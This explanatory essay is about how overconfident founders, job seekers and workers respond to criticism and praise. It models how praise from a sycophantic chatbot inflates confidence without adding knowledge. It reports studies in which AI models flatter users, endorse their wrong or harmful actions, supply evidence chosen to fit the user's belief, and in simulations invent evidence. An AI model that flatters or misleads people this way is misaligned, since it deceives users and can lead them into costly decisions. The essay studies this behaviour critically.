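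The researchers also counted radical pivots, which are major changes to what a firm offers or whom it sells to. The clerk would make one if she turned her app for dog groomers into one for vets. The 2020 paper had reported that trained founders pivoted more often, but the larger sample did not confirm this. Trained founders were 8.3 points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues think a theory helps founders work out early which alternatives are worth trying, so they don't cling to the first plan or try one change after another.

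Trained firms earned about €7,000 more on average during the study. This figure is less reliable than the one for stopping, because many firms had no revenue and one earned €1.49 million. A single firm of that size raises the average of a group of 380 by about €3,900, so the result could depend heavily on which group a few large earners happened to be in. The researchers followed firms for at most 16 months, and only nine months in London, which is too short to tell whether the abandoned projects would have failed.

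Replications by other teams would also be useful. The only replication of the 2020 study listed in the replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science project, is the 2024 paper, which shares three authors with the 2020 study and includes the original data.

Still, these trials are the strongest evidence here that founders can learn to stop sooner. Both the treatment and control groups received frank feedback, so the trials did not compare criticism with praise. The difference came from teaching founders to decide what evidence would count against their plans.

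### How an opinion changes an idea

Criticism can lead a founder to improve a plan or drop it. *Opportunity confidence and idea revision* (2026) reports two online experiments. In the first, 400 people read about an idea for a fresh-food delivery service and rated their confidence in it on scales from 1 to 100. They then read that someone was either very fond of the idea or very sceptical of it, rated their confidence again, and could rewrite the idea.

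People who read the favourable opinion ended up about 12 points more confident than those who read the sceptical one. The implied difference was about 19 points when the opinion came from a successful entrepreneur, and only about 5 when it came from someone with no standing in business. Neither person gave reasons, so readers were responding to status alone.

People with less confidence rewrote more of the idea. In the second experiment, all 200 participants read the successful entrepreneur's sceptical opinion, then half wrote three arguments for the idea and half wrote three against it. Arguing against the idea lowered their confidence further, and lower confidence again led to more rewriting. This suggests that praise can do harm even when a founder would have gone ahead anyway, because it gives her less reason to fix what is wrong.

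The experiments measured how much of the text people changed, not whether they improved it. The participants also had no stake in the delivery service, whereas founders often see their ideas as part of who they are. Grimes (2018) argues in *The Pivot* that this attachment can make founders resist revising their ideas, and that revising an idea in response to feedback may even weaken it if the founder stops feeling that it is hers. The clerk might willingly rewrite a stranger's food delivery plan but resist changing her own app.

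### When criticism stops the wrong people

This evidence would be less encouraging if the critics were usually wrong. In one comparison that Åstebro and Koehler describe, 51 venture capitalists judged early-stage projects and classified between 17% and 40% correctly on average, depending on the test. A simple formula that gave every factor equal weight classified 60% correctly. The Canadian analysts got 79% right, but on a different task, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

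Founders like to quote experts who turned out to be wrong. According to the journal's summary of *Learning from Feedback*, many venture capitalists reportedly turned Jeff Bezos down when he was launching Amazon. A few cases like his could outweigh many correct rejections because returns to new ventures are so uneven.

If all 411 Canadian inventors with a D or an E had ignored the advice and spent another $5,000 each, they would have spent about $2.1 million in total. If the same 15 products had reached the market, they would have needed to earn an average of about $137,000 each to cover it. That seems unlikely unless one of them was a spectacular success, since the typical D-rated product lost money. This rough calculation is weaker support for the analysts' advice if some inventors dropped good ideas because of the grade, since those ideas would be missing from the 15.

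Discouragement may also harm some founders more than others. Howell found that the effect of negative feedback was twice as large among women founders. Smith School of Business' *newbie entrepreneurs not too cocky to learn*, an account of an earlier version of the study, notes that women founders tend to be less confident and optimistic than men.

The doubling alone doesn't show whether women react too much or men react too little. But the same bad news can help one founder and harm another if they start with different beliefs. Suppose a man and a woman have equally good ventures, each with a 30% chance of success after the judges' low ranking, and a venture is worth pursuing if its chance is above 25%. The ranking lowers his estimate of his own chance from 60% to 50%, and hers from 35% to 20%. He is right to continue, though he will probably spend too much on the venture. She gives up a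 venture she should have kept. Someone who starts out underconfident, as she did, may need to hear that her plan is better than she thinks.

### Which criticism is useful

Criticism can be right most of the time and still not help. A critic who told all 559 Canadian inventors that their ideas would never sell would have been right 89% of the time, ten percentage points more often than the analysts, but no inventor could have learned from this whether her idea was one of the better ones.

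A friend's warning that most apps fail may correct the clerk's estimate if she had assumed that most succeed, but it can't help her judge this app because it applies equally to every app. She would learn more from hearing that groomers already get free booking software with their card readers, because a frank critic would not raise that objection to an app that did something new. The Harvard students may have heard this kind of specific criticism from classmates who had run businesses. She should also ask successful or famous critics for their reasons, since people seem to defer to such critics even when the critics give none.

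Any critic may be wrong, so it also helps if the founder can test the objection without spending much time or money. The clerk could ask 20 groomers for a $50 deposit, and decide beforehand to drop or change the plan if fewer than five pay. If the friend was right about the free software, she finds out after a few phone calls. If he was wrong, the deposits give her a reason to continue that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of her. A test like this would also reduce the harm to an underconfident founder, who might otherwise give up on hearing the objection.

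The best time for all this is before she resigns. If she is like the Canadian inventors, she will discount advice more easily after a year of evenings working on the app than after a weekend. Mature ventures also reacted less to feedback in Howell's competitions. That may be partly reasonable, because a founder with paying customers has better evidence than a judge's ranking.

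## How do wrong expectations affect career choices?

People also misjudge their prospects as employees. Suppose the payroll clerk gives up on the app and asks a chatbot whether she should resign and look for a better job. The answer depends on how long the search will take and what employers will offer her. Researchers can check expectations like these more easily than a founder's hope of "success", because they can find out whether a job seeker who expected to be working by June had a job by then.

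### How long job seekers expect to wait

In *Unemployed but Optimistic*, Spinnewijn (2015) found that unemployed people greatly overestimate how quickly they will find work. The evidence comes from repeated interviews with 1,487 job seekers in Michigan and Maryland between 1996 and 1998. On average, they expected to find work in 6.8 weeks but took more than 23. Only one in ten expected to need more than three further months, but half of all the job seekers did.

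Job seekers' optimism varies with how long they have been looking for work. Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2021), in *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, mainly used a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which asked unemployed people for the percentage chance that they would have a job within three months. The average answer was 8 percentage points too high. People who had recently lost their jobs were about right on average, while those who had been out of work for many months were far too optimistic.

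When Mueller and colleagues compared each job seeker's answers over time, estimates of the chance of finding work stayed roughly flat. In a second survey, of people claiming unemployment benefits in New Jersey in 2009 and 2010, these estimates rose by about 2 percentage points a month.

A group of job seekers can start out accurate and become too optimistic without anyone's prospects getting worse. Suppose 100 job seekers all put their chance of finding work in the next three months at 40%. Half of them have a 60% chance and half have a 20% chance, so 40 find work and the group's forecast is exactly right. Of the 60 who remain, 40 have the 20% chance, so only 20 people (33%) find work in the next three months. By then, 32 of the 40 people still looking have the 20% chance. If they still put their chance at 40%, they are too optimistic, because each should have inferred from six months without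 an offer that she is probably in the group with the lower chance.

Mueller and colleagues estimate that this kind of sorting explains about 85% of the fall in job-finding rates over a spell of unemployment, though with a wide margin of error. They also found that people with good prospects tend to be too pessimistic. An adviser who agrees with whatever a job seeker believes would therefore leave both groups' mistaken expectations uncorrected.

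But a candid adviser shouldn't ignore the job seeker's own view. Among people who rated their chances lowest, 18% found work within three months, compared with 72% of those who rated them highest. People who rated their chances 10 percentage points higher than others did were about 6 points more likely to find a job. Among those who had been unemployed for seven months or more, the difference was only 3.5 points, so confidence deserves less weight the longer a search has lasted.

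### Search, savings and the lowest acceptable wage

Spinnewijn modelled mathematically how optimism would change behaviour. The simplest effect is on savings. Someone with $7,000 who expects to work again in seven weeks may spend $1,000 a week. She would have to live on about $300 a week to make the money last 23 weeks.

Optimism can also make a job seeker too choosy. The lowest wage she will accept, which economists call her reservation wage, should depend on how soon she expects a better offer. Suppose the clerk is out of work and is offered $46,000 a year. If a $50,000 job would come along a month later, waiting for it would cost her about $3,800 in pay, which the higher salary would make up in a year. If it would take six months, waiting would cost her $23,000, which would take almost six years to make up.

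The effect on how hard people search is less certain because it depends on two beliefs. A person may overestimate her chance of finding work however much she searches, or she may misjudge how much extra searching would help. The first mistake can make her search less, while overrating the value of extra searching would make her search more. In the Michigan and Maryland survey, people who searched twice as often found work 3.4 weeks sooner but expected to find it only 2 weeks sooner. They may have underrated the value of searching, but Spinnewijn acknowledges that people with better prospects might also search more.

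Mueller and colleagues also use a model to estimate that correcting job seekers' beliefs would reduce the incidence of long-term unemployment by 11% to 12%, because people with poor prospects would accept lower offers sooner. Most long-term unemployment would remain, since it has many causes besides optimism.

### When raised hopes changed the search

Two field experiments come closer to showing what happens when someone raises a job seeker's hopes. In *How do Digital Platforms affect Employment and Job Search?*, Kelley, Ksoll and Magruder (2023) studied 2,662 recent graduates of vocational courses in India. Many already had high expectations. On average they wanted at least 12,000 rupees a month, about 20% more than the employed graduates were earning.

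The researchers randomly chose 70% of the graduates to join Job Shikari, a portal that sent job advertisements by text message, and the portal notified them that they were registered. Some also received priority in the portal's rankings without being told. Graduates with priority received about 19 job messages each over the study, and the other registered graduates received fewer than two.

Over roughly the next year, graduates in the ordinary group were 9.2 percentage points less likely to be working than those the researchers had left off the portal, a relative drop of about 30%. In the priority group, the drop was only 4.8 points. Kelley and colleagues argue that the welcome message led graduates to hold out for good offers from the portal. Graduates who received many advertisements learned that the jobs paid about 10,000 rupees and were mostly in Delhi, and some went back to taking jobs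 nearby.

The evidence for the employment effects is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The ordinary group's reservation wage rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance. The priority group's reservation wage was about 5% lower than the ordinary group's, a difference less likely to be chance. Some priority graduates might also have found work through the portal, but it produced few matches, and the recovery was strongest in regions far from Delhi, where the portal's jobs were least useful.

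A chatbot that assures the clerk she'll easily find something better could have a similar effect, because it would raise her expectations without bringing her any offers. This is an inference, since the trial tested a different kind of message on a different group of people. But the trial does suggest that false hope can harm people by leading them to turn down ordinary jobs, and that specific facts about real vacancies can undo some of the harm.

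The second experiment had nearly the opposite result. In *The Search for Good Jobs*, Bandiera, Bassi and colleagues (2025) followed young job seekers in Uganda's cities for six years. They offered some participants vocational training, others introductions to employers, and others both. Training made job seekers more optimistic, and they searched harder and approached better firms. Trainees who were also offered introductions became discouraged, apparently because employers called back less often than they had hoped, and they searched less and aimed lower. In the long run, they did worse than trainees who weren't offered introductions, largely because they ended up at weaker firms.

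Both groups of trainees were offered training, so a difference in skills is unlikely to explain this. The discouraged group probably read too much into a few disappointing responses. Optimism seems to have helped in Uganda because people acted on it by approaching better employers, whereas the Indian graduates could wait for the next text message.

### Truck drivers who expected more miles

Overestimation can also keep people in jobs. *Worker overconfidence* (Hoffman and Burks, 2020) followed 895 newly trained drivers at a large American trucking company. Every week for up to two years, the researchers asked the drivers how many miles they expected to drive the following week. The company paid by the mile, so these were also forecasts of earnings. The company never saw the answers, so drivers had little reason to exaggerate.

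At first, drivers' forecasts were about 500 miles a week too high on average, or a quarter of the distance they drove. After 100 weeks, the forecasts were still 150 to 200 miles too high. Individual drivers overestimated in 65% of weeks, and their mileage varied a lot with weather, traffic and delays at loading docks. That variation may have slowed their learning, because they could blame a bad week on conditions rather than on their forecasts.

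Drivers answered only 28% of the weekly questions, but adjusting for differences between those who answered and those who didn't barely changed the estimates. To test whether drivers were just being careless, Hoffman and Burks randomly offered some drivers at a second company up to $50 a week for accurate forecasts. The money had no detectable effect. Telling drivers that truckers tend to overestimate their miles lowered the forecasts somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade. The effect of a single warning from an adviser, human or AI, might fade in the same way.

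Among drivers with the same actual record, each additional 100 miles they forecast was associated with a 6% lower chance of quitting. If the forecasts caused this, correcting a 500-mile overestimate would raise the chance of quitting by roughly a third. But this is a correlation, and a driver who loves the job might both forecast more miles and stay.

Using a model, Hoffman and Burks estimated that drivers would be moderately better off without overconfidence because they would make better decisions about when to leave. The company's profits would be substantially lower because it pays to train new drivers and loses that investment when they quit.

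Overestimation can therefore make someone stay or leave, depending on which option she overrates. The clerk may stay in payroll too long if she overrates her chance of promotion, or resign too soon if she overrates what other employers would pay. A chatbot that agrees with whichever option she already favors would encourage either mistake.

### The coin-toss experiment

Some people may need a push to leave a job. In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could settle it with a virtual coin toss. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) analyses 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 893 about starting a business. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months after the toss. Here, "heads" means a result in favour of making a change.

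The coin toss influenced even serious decisions, although it contained no information about them. For questions that independent raters had classed as important, heads made people 11 percentage points more likely to report a change. For quitting a job, the increase was about 6 points after two months and 7 points after six months.

People who made a change were happier later, but they may have had better options to begin with, so this doesn't show that changing made them happier. Comparing people who got heads with those who got tails is fairer, because the coin landed at random and the two groups should have been similar. If the coin affected happiness only by causing some people to change, the effect of changing is the difference in average happiness between the two groups divided by the difference in the share who changed.

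On important questions, this calculation gives a gain of 2.2 points on a ten-point scale after six months. For quitting a job, the implied difference between the heads and tails groups was only about 0.36 points. Dividing that by the 7% who quit because of the coin gives an effect of 5.2 points per person.

A gain of that size is hard to believe. Participants who had tossed a coin over important questions rated their happiness at about 7 out of 10 on average, so few of them had room to improve by 5 points. With its margin of error, the estimate ranges from 0.7 to 9.7 points. The estimate for starting a business was 5.3 points, but it is so uncertain that the true effect could be a large drop in happiness. Levitt found no clear effect of either decision on happiness two months after the toss. The results are therefore better evidence that quitting helped some undecided people than of how much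 it helped them.

The participants were also unusual. Many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All were willing to use a coin toss to help make a decision about their lives. They reported their own actions and happiness, and many did not answer the later surveys. Levitt checked some answers with friends whom participants had named, and concluded that the coin's effect on decisions was probably overstated but that the happiness estimates were less likely to be badly biased. People who got heads but didn't make the change may also have felt worse for ignoring the coin, which would make changing look better than it was.

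Levitt nevertheless concluded from the study that people who can't decide should choose the option that represents a change, according to *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release from the journal's publisher. If he is right, people are often too cautious. A clerk who is too cautious to leave a job paying $50,000 a year for one paying $58,000 gives up $40,000 over five years.

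But Levitt's rule is for people who find the choice close. It offers little support for encouraging someone who has no savings and is already sure she wants to resign. A coin toss also favours change half the time, whatever the person was leaning towards. A sycophantic chatbot would favour the option the user was already leaning towards, so the cautious people who most needed Levitt's advice would be the least likely to hear it.

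### How career moves differ from ventures

None of these studies tested AI advice, but they help show where affirming career advice could do the most damage. Many career moves, unlike ventures, need somebody else's agreement. If a chatbot persuades the clerk that she is ready to be a finance director, she still has to convince an employer, and if she is rejected, she has lost a few evenings of writing applications. She could launch her app, however, without anyone's approval. Employers are imperfect safeguards because they hire in their own interest. The trucking company, for example, had little financial reason to correct its drivers' forecasts.

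Career moves also differ in when the wages stop. Someone who signs an offer before resigning may not miss a payday, but someone who resigns to start a company or look for work loses her salary at once. The clerk, on $50,000 a year, would lose about $6,500 in a search of 6.8 weeks and about $22,000 in one of 23 weeks. She might do better than the job seekers in Michigan and Maryland, but she would be taking the risk before any employer had assessed her.

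Feedback can be slow in both cases, but a founder can at least see whether customers are paying. A job seeker who hears nothing may not know whether to blame her experience, her salary demand or bad luck. Feedback on retraining can be even slower, because a student may pay fees for two years before she finds out whether anyone will hire her. Even frequent feedback may not correct expectations, as the truck drivers remained too optimistic despite seeing their mileage every week.

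Many moves are also hard to reverse. The trucking company let former drivers reapply, but of the inexperienced drivers who joined and quit in 2002 and 2003, fewer than 8% had returned by the end of 2009. Most may not have wanted to return. Starting a business can be even harder to reverse if it leaves the founder in debt.

The table applies these differences to some common questions. The ratings are inferences from the evidence above, and a person's savings or family obligations could change them.

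| Career question | Who else must agree? | Likely cost of a mistake | Exposure to affirming advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I apply for a better job while I'm employed? | An employer | A few evenings | Low |
| Should I leave for a job I've been offered? | The new employer already has | A worse job, and perhaps no way back | Moderate |
| Should I resign and then start looking? | Nobody | Wages from the first day | High |
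| I'm out of work. Should I refuse this offer and wait? | Nobody | Wages until the next offer | High |
| Should I pay to retrain? | Usually only a course provider, which may want the fee | Fees and perhaps years of wages | High |
| Should I stay where I am? | Usually nobody | Better pay or work elsewhere | High for someone who is too cautious |

Retraining may be riskier when the new field is AI, because chatbots may overstate its prospects. An unemployed person who turns down a job offer can lose as much in wages as someone who resigns, though doing so looks less dramatic. Wrongly staying in a job is probably the hardest mistake to notice, because people never learn what they would have earned in the jobs they didn't apply for.

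## How can agreement raise confidence without adding knowledge?

A chatbot that agrees with a mistaken founder can leave her mistake uncorrected and also make her more confident in her plan. She may treat the agreement as new evidence, even if the chatbot would have agreed with a much worse plan.

How much she should learn from praise depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that praise if the plan is good divided by the probability of getting it if the plan is bad. To update her belief, she converts her chance of success into odds (a 20% chance is 20 to 80, or 0.25) and multiplies the odds by this ratio.

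odds after the advice = odds before × likelihood ratio

### What praise from a sycophant is worth

Suppose a cook wants to open a café. Her chance of success is 20%, and she would gain $200,000 if the café succeeded and lose $80,000 if it failed. She would need a 28.6% chance of success to break even on average (80,000 ÷ 280,000), so she should stay in her job unless she learns something that raises her estimate above that.

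She describes the plan to a chatbot that praises 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio of its praise is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. Praise raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.26, or her chance from 20% to 21%, and she should still stay in her job.

But the cook doesn't know how often the chatbot praises bad plans. If she assumes it praises only 30% of them, she will use a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 30, or about 3.2. She will then put her chance at 44% and open the café.

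The table covers 1,000 cooks in her position, 200 with good plans and 800 with bad ones. The candid adviser in the first row really does praise only 30% of bad plans.

| What the cooks do | Good cafés opened | Bad cafés opened | Average result per cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a candid adviser | 190 | 240 | +$18,800 |
| Ignore the sycophant and stay out | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Trust the sycophant | 190 | 720 | −$19,600 |
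| Open without asking anyone | 200 | 800 | −$24,000 |

The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by deciding with it than by making the best choice without it. The cook's best choice without advice is to stay out, so the candid adviser is worth $18,800 to her. The sycophant is worth nothing, because she should stay out whether it praises the plan or criticises it.

Praise from an adviser who praised every plan would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and would be useless to everyone. The sycophant here occasionally criticises plans, and does so twice as often for bad plans as for good ones. That would help a cook with a 35% chance of success, who would open without advice but should not open after criticism. On average, she would gain about $1,700 from consulting the sycophant and $32,900 from consulting the candid adviser.

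The first cook will open the café if she thinks fewer than about 59% of bad plans get praise, so her mistake doesn't have to be as large as confusing 90% with 30%.

Her error also grows if she keeps asking. Suppose she returns to the chatbot twice, gets more praise, and treats each answer as an independent opinion. Her estimate rises from 44% to 72% and then to 89%. Her real chance would be only 23% even if the three answers were independent. They probably aren't, because they come from the same model.

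### Forgetting what is out of sight

The cook sees the praise for her own plan but not for the other 719 bad ones. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested how well people allow for information that a source leaves out. Participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of six random numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them at least three of the other five, including every number on the side of 100 they had guessed.

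For example, a participant sees 110 and guesses "above". The computer shows her 130, 130 and 150 and withholds two others. She knows the computer's rule, so she can work out that both missing numbers are below 100 and probably average about 70. Her best estimate is therefore 110, but if she averages only the numbers on her screen, she gets 130.

Many participants did that, although they had answered questions showing they understood the rule. When Enke added a reminder about the numbers they couldn't see, the neglect fell by about half. This suggests many people had not thought about the missing numbers. The cook may find it even harder to allow for what she can't see, because nobody has told her the chatbot's rule.

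### Evidence made to fit the user's theory

A chatbot can also agree by supplying examples that fit what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically why this would mislead even someone who updates her beliefs perfectly. If the chatbot draws the examples from her own hypothesis but she thinks they come from the world, she will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

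Suppose the payroll clerk thinks that either 80% or 30% of dog groomers would want her scheduling app, and considers the two equally likely. She tells the chatbot that most groomers would want it and asks for ten typical reactions. The chatbot writes reactions that match her description, so eight are keen and two are not. If she treats these as the reactions of ten real groomers, she should become 99.5% sure that the higher figure is right.

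But the chatbot would have written the same eight keen reactions if the lower figure were right. The true likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her confidence in the higher figure should still be 50%. If she had asked ten real groomers and only three had been keen, it would have fallen below 1%.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic psychology puzzle, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". The rule in this experiment was "even numbers". Over three rounds, participants proposed a rule, received more sequences from an AI, and rated how likely their rule was to be right.

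Some participants used a GPT model with no special instructions. For others, the researchers told the model to give examples that either confirmed or contradicted the participant's rule. Another group received random sequences of even numbers.

Only 5.9% of people with the ordinary model found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary model and by 9.5 points with the confirming one. It fell by 20.6 points among people who saw examples that contradicted their rule and by 56.8 points among those who saw random sequences. The ordinary and confirming models had statistically equivalent effects on discovery and confidence.

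Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but their loss of confidence was useful. Someone who thinks the rule is "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 38, 4, 90 knows her rule is wrong, even if she can't work out the real one. With the confirming model, she might see 10, 12, 14, which fits both her rule and the real one, so she can't tell which is correct.

The puzzle was abstract and the stakes were low, so the effects may differ in size for business plans. The ordinary model may also have been trying to follow instructions, because a person who states a theory and asks for help could seem to want examples of it, but that would not change the result for the user.

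A founder who asks only for reasons her idea will work puts herself in the confirming group. The clerk might hear that groomers miss calls while washing dogs, that many keep paper diaries, and that missed appointments cost them money. All of this could be true even if groomers would rather use the free software that comes with their card readers than pay for her app. To find out whether they would pay, she needs to look for evidence that would be surprising if her theory were right, such as a groomer who tried a paid app and cancelled it.

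### One-sided questions

The clerk may not realise that she is asking for only one side. Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants for *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* and found that people's beliefs shape the words they search for. In one study, people chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term to find out more. Those who thought it was healthy tended to write terms about benefits. Only 8% reported that they were trying to confirm what they believed.

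Leung and Urminsky randomly showed 774 people ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite questions, such as whether nuclear energy is good or whether it is bad. People's later beliefs leaned towards the question they had been given, by about half a standard deviation on topics such as nuclear energy and gas prices, even though ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the other side. A token paragraph on risks might therefore do little to temper a founder's confidence when she asks why her café will succeed.

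Even founders who know they have heard only one side may be swayed by it. In Brenner, Koehler and Tversky's *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), students read about legal disputes and predicted how many of 20 jurors would favour the plaintiff. The researchers repeatedly told them that the jurors had read both sides' arguments. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes on average, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The arguments added no facts to the background that everyone had read.

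Students with one side's arguments were also slightly more confident than those with both, and generally less accurate. A consistent story seems to make people more confident even when they are missing half the arguments. Brenner and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by requiring students to rate the strength of the other side's case. A founder could do the same by rating the case against her plan before she decides. In Leung and Urminsky's studies, however, prompting users to correct for their narrow searches did little, and broadening the results worked better.

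### Does knowing about sycophancy help?

All these mistakes involve people who reason imperfectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a user who reasons perfectly from what she knows. She wants to learn whether a claim is true and starts out 50% confident that it is. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion based on her current belief, and the chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she just stated, and it may invent evidence to do so.

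Each piece of evidence is weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But a naive user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial, will pass 99% confidence in a false claim once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. Users reached this confidence in half of the simulated conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Even when only one answer in ten was sycophantic, the rate was higher than with an impartial chatbot.

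Preventing the chatbot from lying helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still mislead the user by choosing which facts to report. In the simulation, 60% of real evidence points towards the truth, so an impartial chatbot would support a false opinion 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can choose between two pieces of evidence, at least one of which will support the false opinion 64% of the time.

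Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. She did far better than the naive user. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, the chart of false certainty runs only to 1.5% for informed users, compared with 60% for naive users. Some error was unavoidable, since even a perfectly calibrated person is wrong in 1% of the cases where she is 99% sure. But when between 10% and 50% of answers were sycophantic, informed users still reached false certainty more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became easier to detect.

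Detecting the flattery protected the user from false certainty but didn't help her learn the truth. When she concluded that the chatbot nearly always flattered her, she ignored it, and her confidence stayed close to 50%. Similarly, the cook who ignores her sycophantic adviser avoids losing $19,600 but doesn't gain the $18,800 that a candid adviser would have been worth.

An adviser can also influence someone who knows exactly how the adviser behaves. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, and their usual example is a prosecutor who wins more convictions from a judge who understands the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose a chatbot praises every good plan and 62% of bad ones, and the cook knows both figures. Praise raises the chance that her plan is good from 20% to 28.7%, just above break-even, so she is right to open. About 70% of such cooks would open cafés, although only 20% have good plans.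 Knowing the figures keeps those who open from losing money on average, but they gain an average of only $320 each, and most of their cafés still fail.

Real people may benefit less from a warning than the simulated user did. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made them trust the chatbot slightly less, but had no detectable effect on how right they thought they had been or on whether they intended to repair the relationship.

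The study could have missed a small benefit, and findings about quarrels with friends may not apply to business plans. But the result makes sense because such a label leaves out how often the chatbot praises bad plans. The cook needs to know whether it praises 30% of them or 90%, and a warning that it "may agree" with her fits either rate.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

The simulated user has no way to check what the chatbot tells her, such as calling a customer, looking at her sales or asking a friend. This assumption probably matters more than the others, such as that she considers a single yes-or-no question and starts with a belief of 50%. Starting closer to the truth lowers the rate of false certainty, but sycophancy still raises it.

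Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built a different mathematical model that includes outside evidence. It represents a belief by H, the logarithm of its odds, so H is zero at 50% and grows as the user becomes surer. In the simplest version, H changes at this rate:

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

Here, a combines how strongly the chatbot echoes the user with how much she enjoys flattery, and r is the strength of her own tendency to return to 50%. The function sinh(H) is close to H when H is small and grows much faster when H is large. A small leaning fades if a is less than 2r. If a is greater than 2r, the leaning grows until the second term offsets the first. With a at 2 and r at 0.5, a slight leaning in either direction ends at about 90% confidence, whatever the truth is.

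In this model, strong, genuine outside evidence can reverse the belief, but stronger feedback makes that harder. Reversal is also harder if the chatbot selects true facts to suit the user. Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate a or r from real people, so we can't use the model to estimate how much evidence a particular founder would need. They also suggest starting several separate conversations with slightly different leanings to test whether the chatbot's evidence changes to match. The cook could ask once as someone eager to open and once as someone hoping for a reason not to.

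Other people can provide outside evidence, but only if they know something. The same team's later model, *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), places users in a social network where people drift towards their contacts' opinions. Without well-informed members, the simulated network remained in a false belief, but a few well-informed people with many contacts could correct it. This result follows partly from the model's assumption that those people move steadily towards the truth and ignore everyone else. It is still a reasonable warning for a founder whose friends have all asked the same chatbot.

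Sales are usually better evidence, because customers have to spend their own money. Suppose the cook can rent a market stall for a month before she opens the café. If her plan is good, she has a 60% chance of reaching her sales target, and if it is bad, she has a 15% chance. Missing the target therefore has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 85, or 0.47. If the chatbot has praised her once and she thinks her plan has a 44% chance of being good, missing the target lowers that to 27%, and she doesn't open the café. If it has praised her twice and her estimate is 72%, missing the target lowers it only to 54%, and she opens anyway.

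In the second case, she may never rent the stall. She puts her chance at 72%, so she expects to open whatever happens there and sees no value in the test. Her real chance is 20%, which would make the test worth $14,400, minus the cost of the stall.

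## How affirming are AI models about plans and ideas?

The cook doesn't know how often her chatbot praises bad plans. Researchers have measured similar behavior in AI models, on a large scale for personal conflicts and on a smaller scale for research papers and business decisions.

### Verdicts on personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral on three sets of prompts. The first was 3,027 general requests for advice. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000, other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone. Another AI model judged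 whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done.

For the general requests, professional advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47 percentage points higher. On the Reddit disputes, the models endorsed the user in 51% of cases, while the human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts in which voters had condemned the user. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, for which there was no human comparison.

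The study appeared in *Science* in 2026. Its main result, as reported in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, was that models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a gap of 49 percentage points, the average of 47 and 51, because a percentage increase can't be calculated from a human rate of zero. If so, the models endorsed about 86% of the people who made general requests, more than twice the human rate.

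These percentages count only answers that took a clear side, which a typical model did for about 885 of the 3,027 general requests. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they also counted implicit endorsement, which may be common. For example, one user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model never said this was right, but it described the user's actions as "unconventional" and attributed them to "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A founder might not recognise such an answer as praise.

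The human baseline is also stricter than the advice most people get, because columnists and Reddit users don't have to face the person they criticise. The payroll clerk's friends would probably be gentler, so the gap between them and a chatbot could be smaller. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline answers probably reflect American norms.

Personal conflicts are also an imperfect proxy for business plans. The Reddit users wanted a moral judgement on something they had already done, whereas the clerk wants a forecast. A model might judge her app more harshly than a quarrel, because so much has been written about why businesses fail, or more leniently, because encouraging a founder seems harmless.

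Still, the Reddit result shows roughly how weak the evidence from an endorsement might be. Even if the models had endorsed every user who was in the right, the likelihood ratio of an endorsement would be 100 ÷ 51, or about 2. If the same rates applied to cafés, praise would raise the cook's chance from 20% to at most 33%, just above her break-even point. Her chance would be lower if the models had failed to endorse some users who were in the right.

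### Real conversations with Claude

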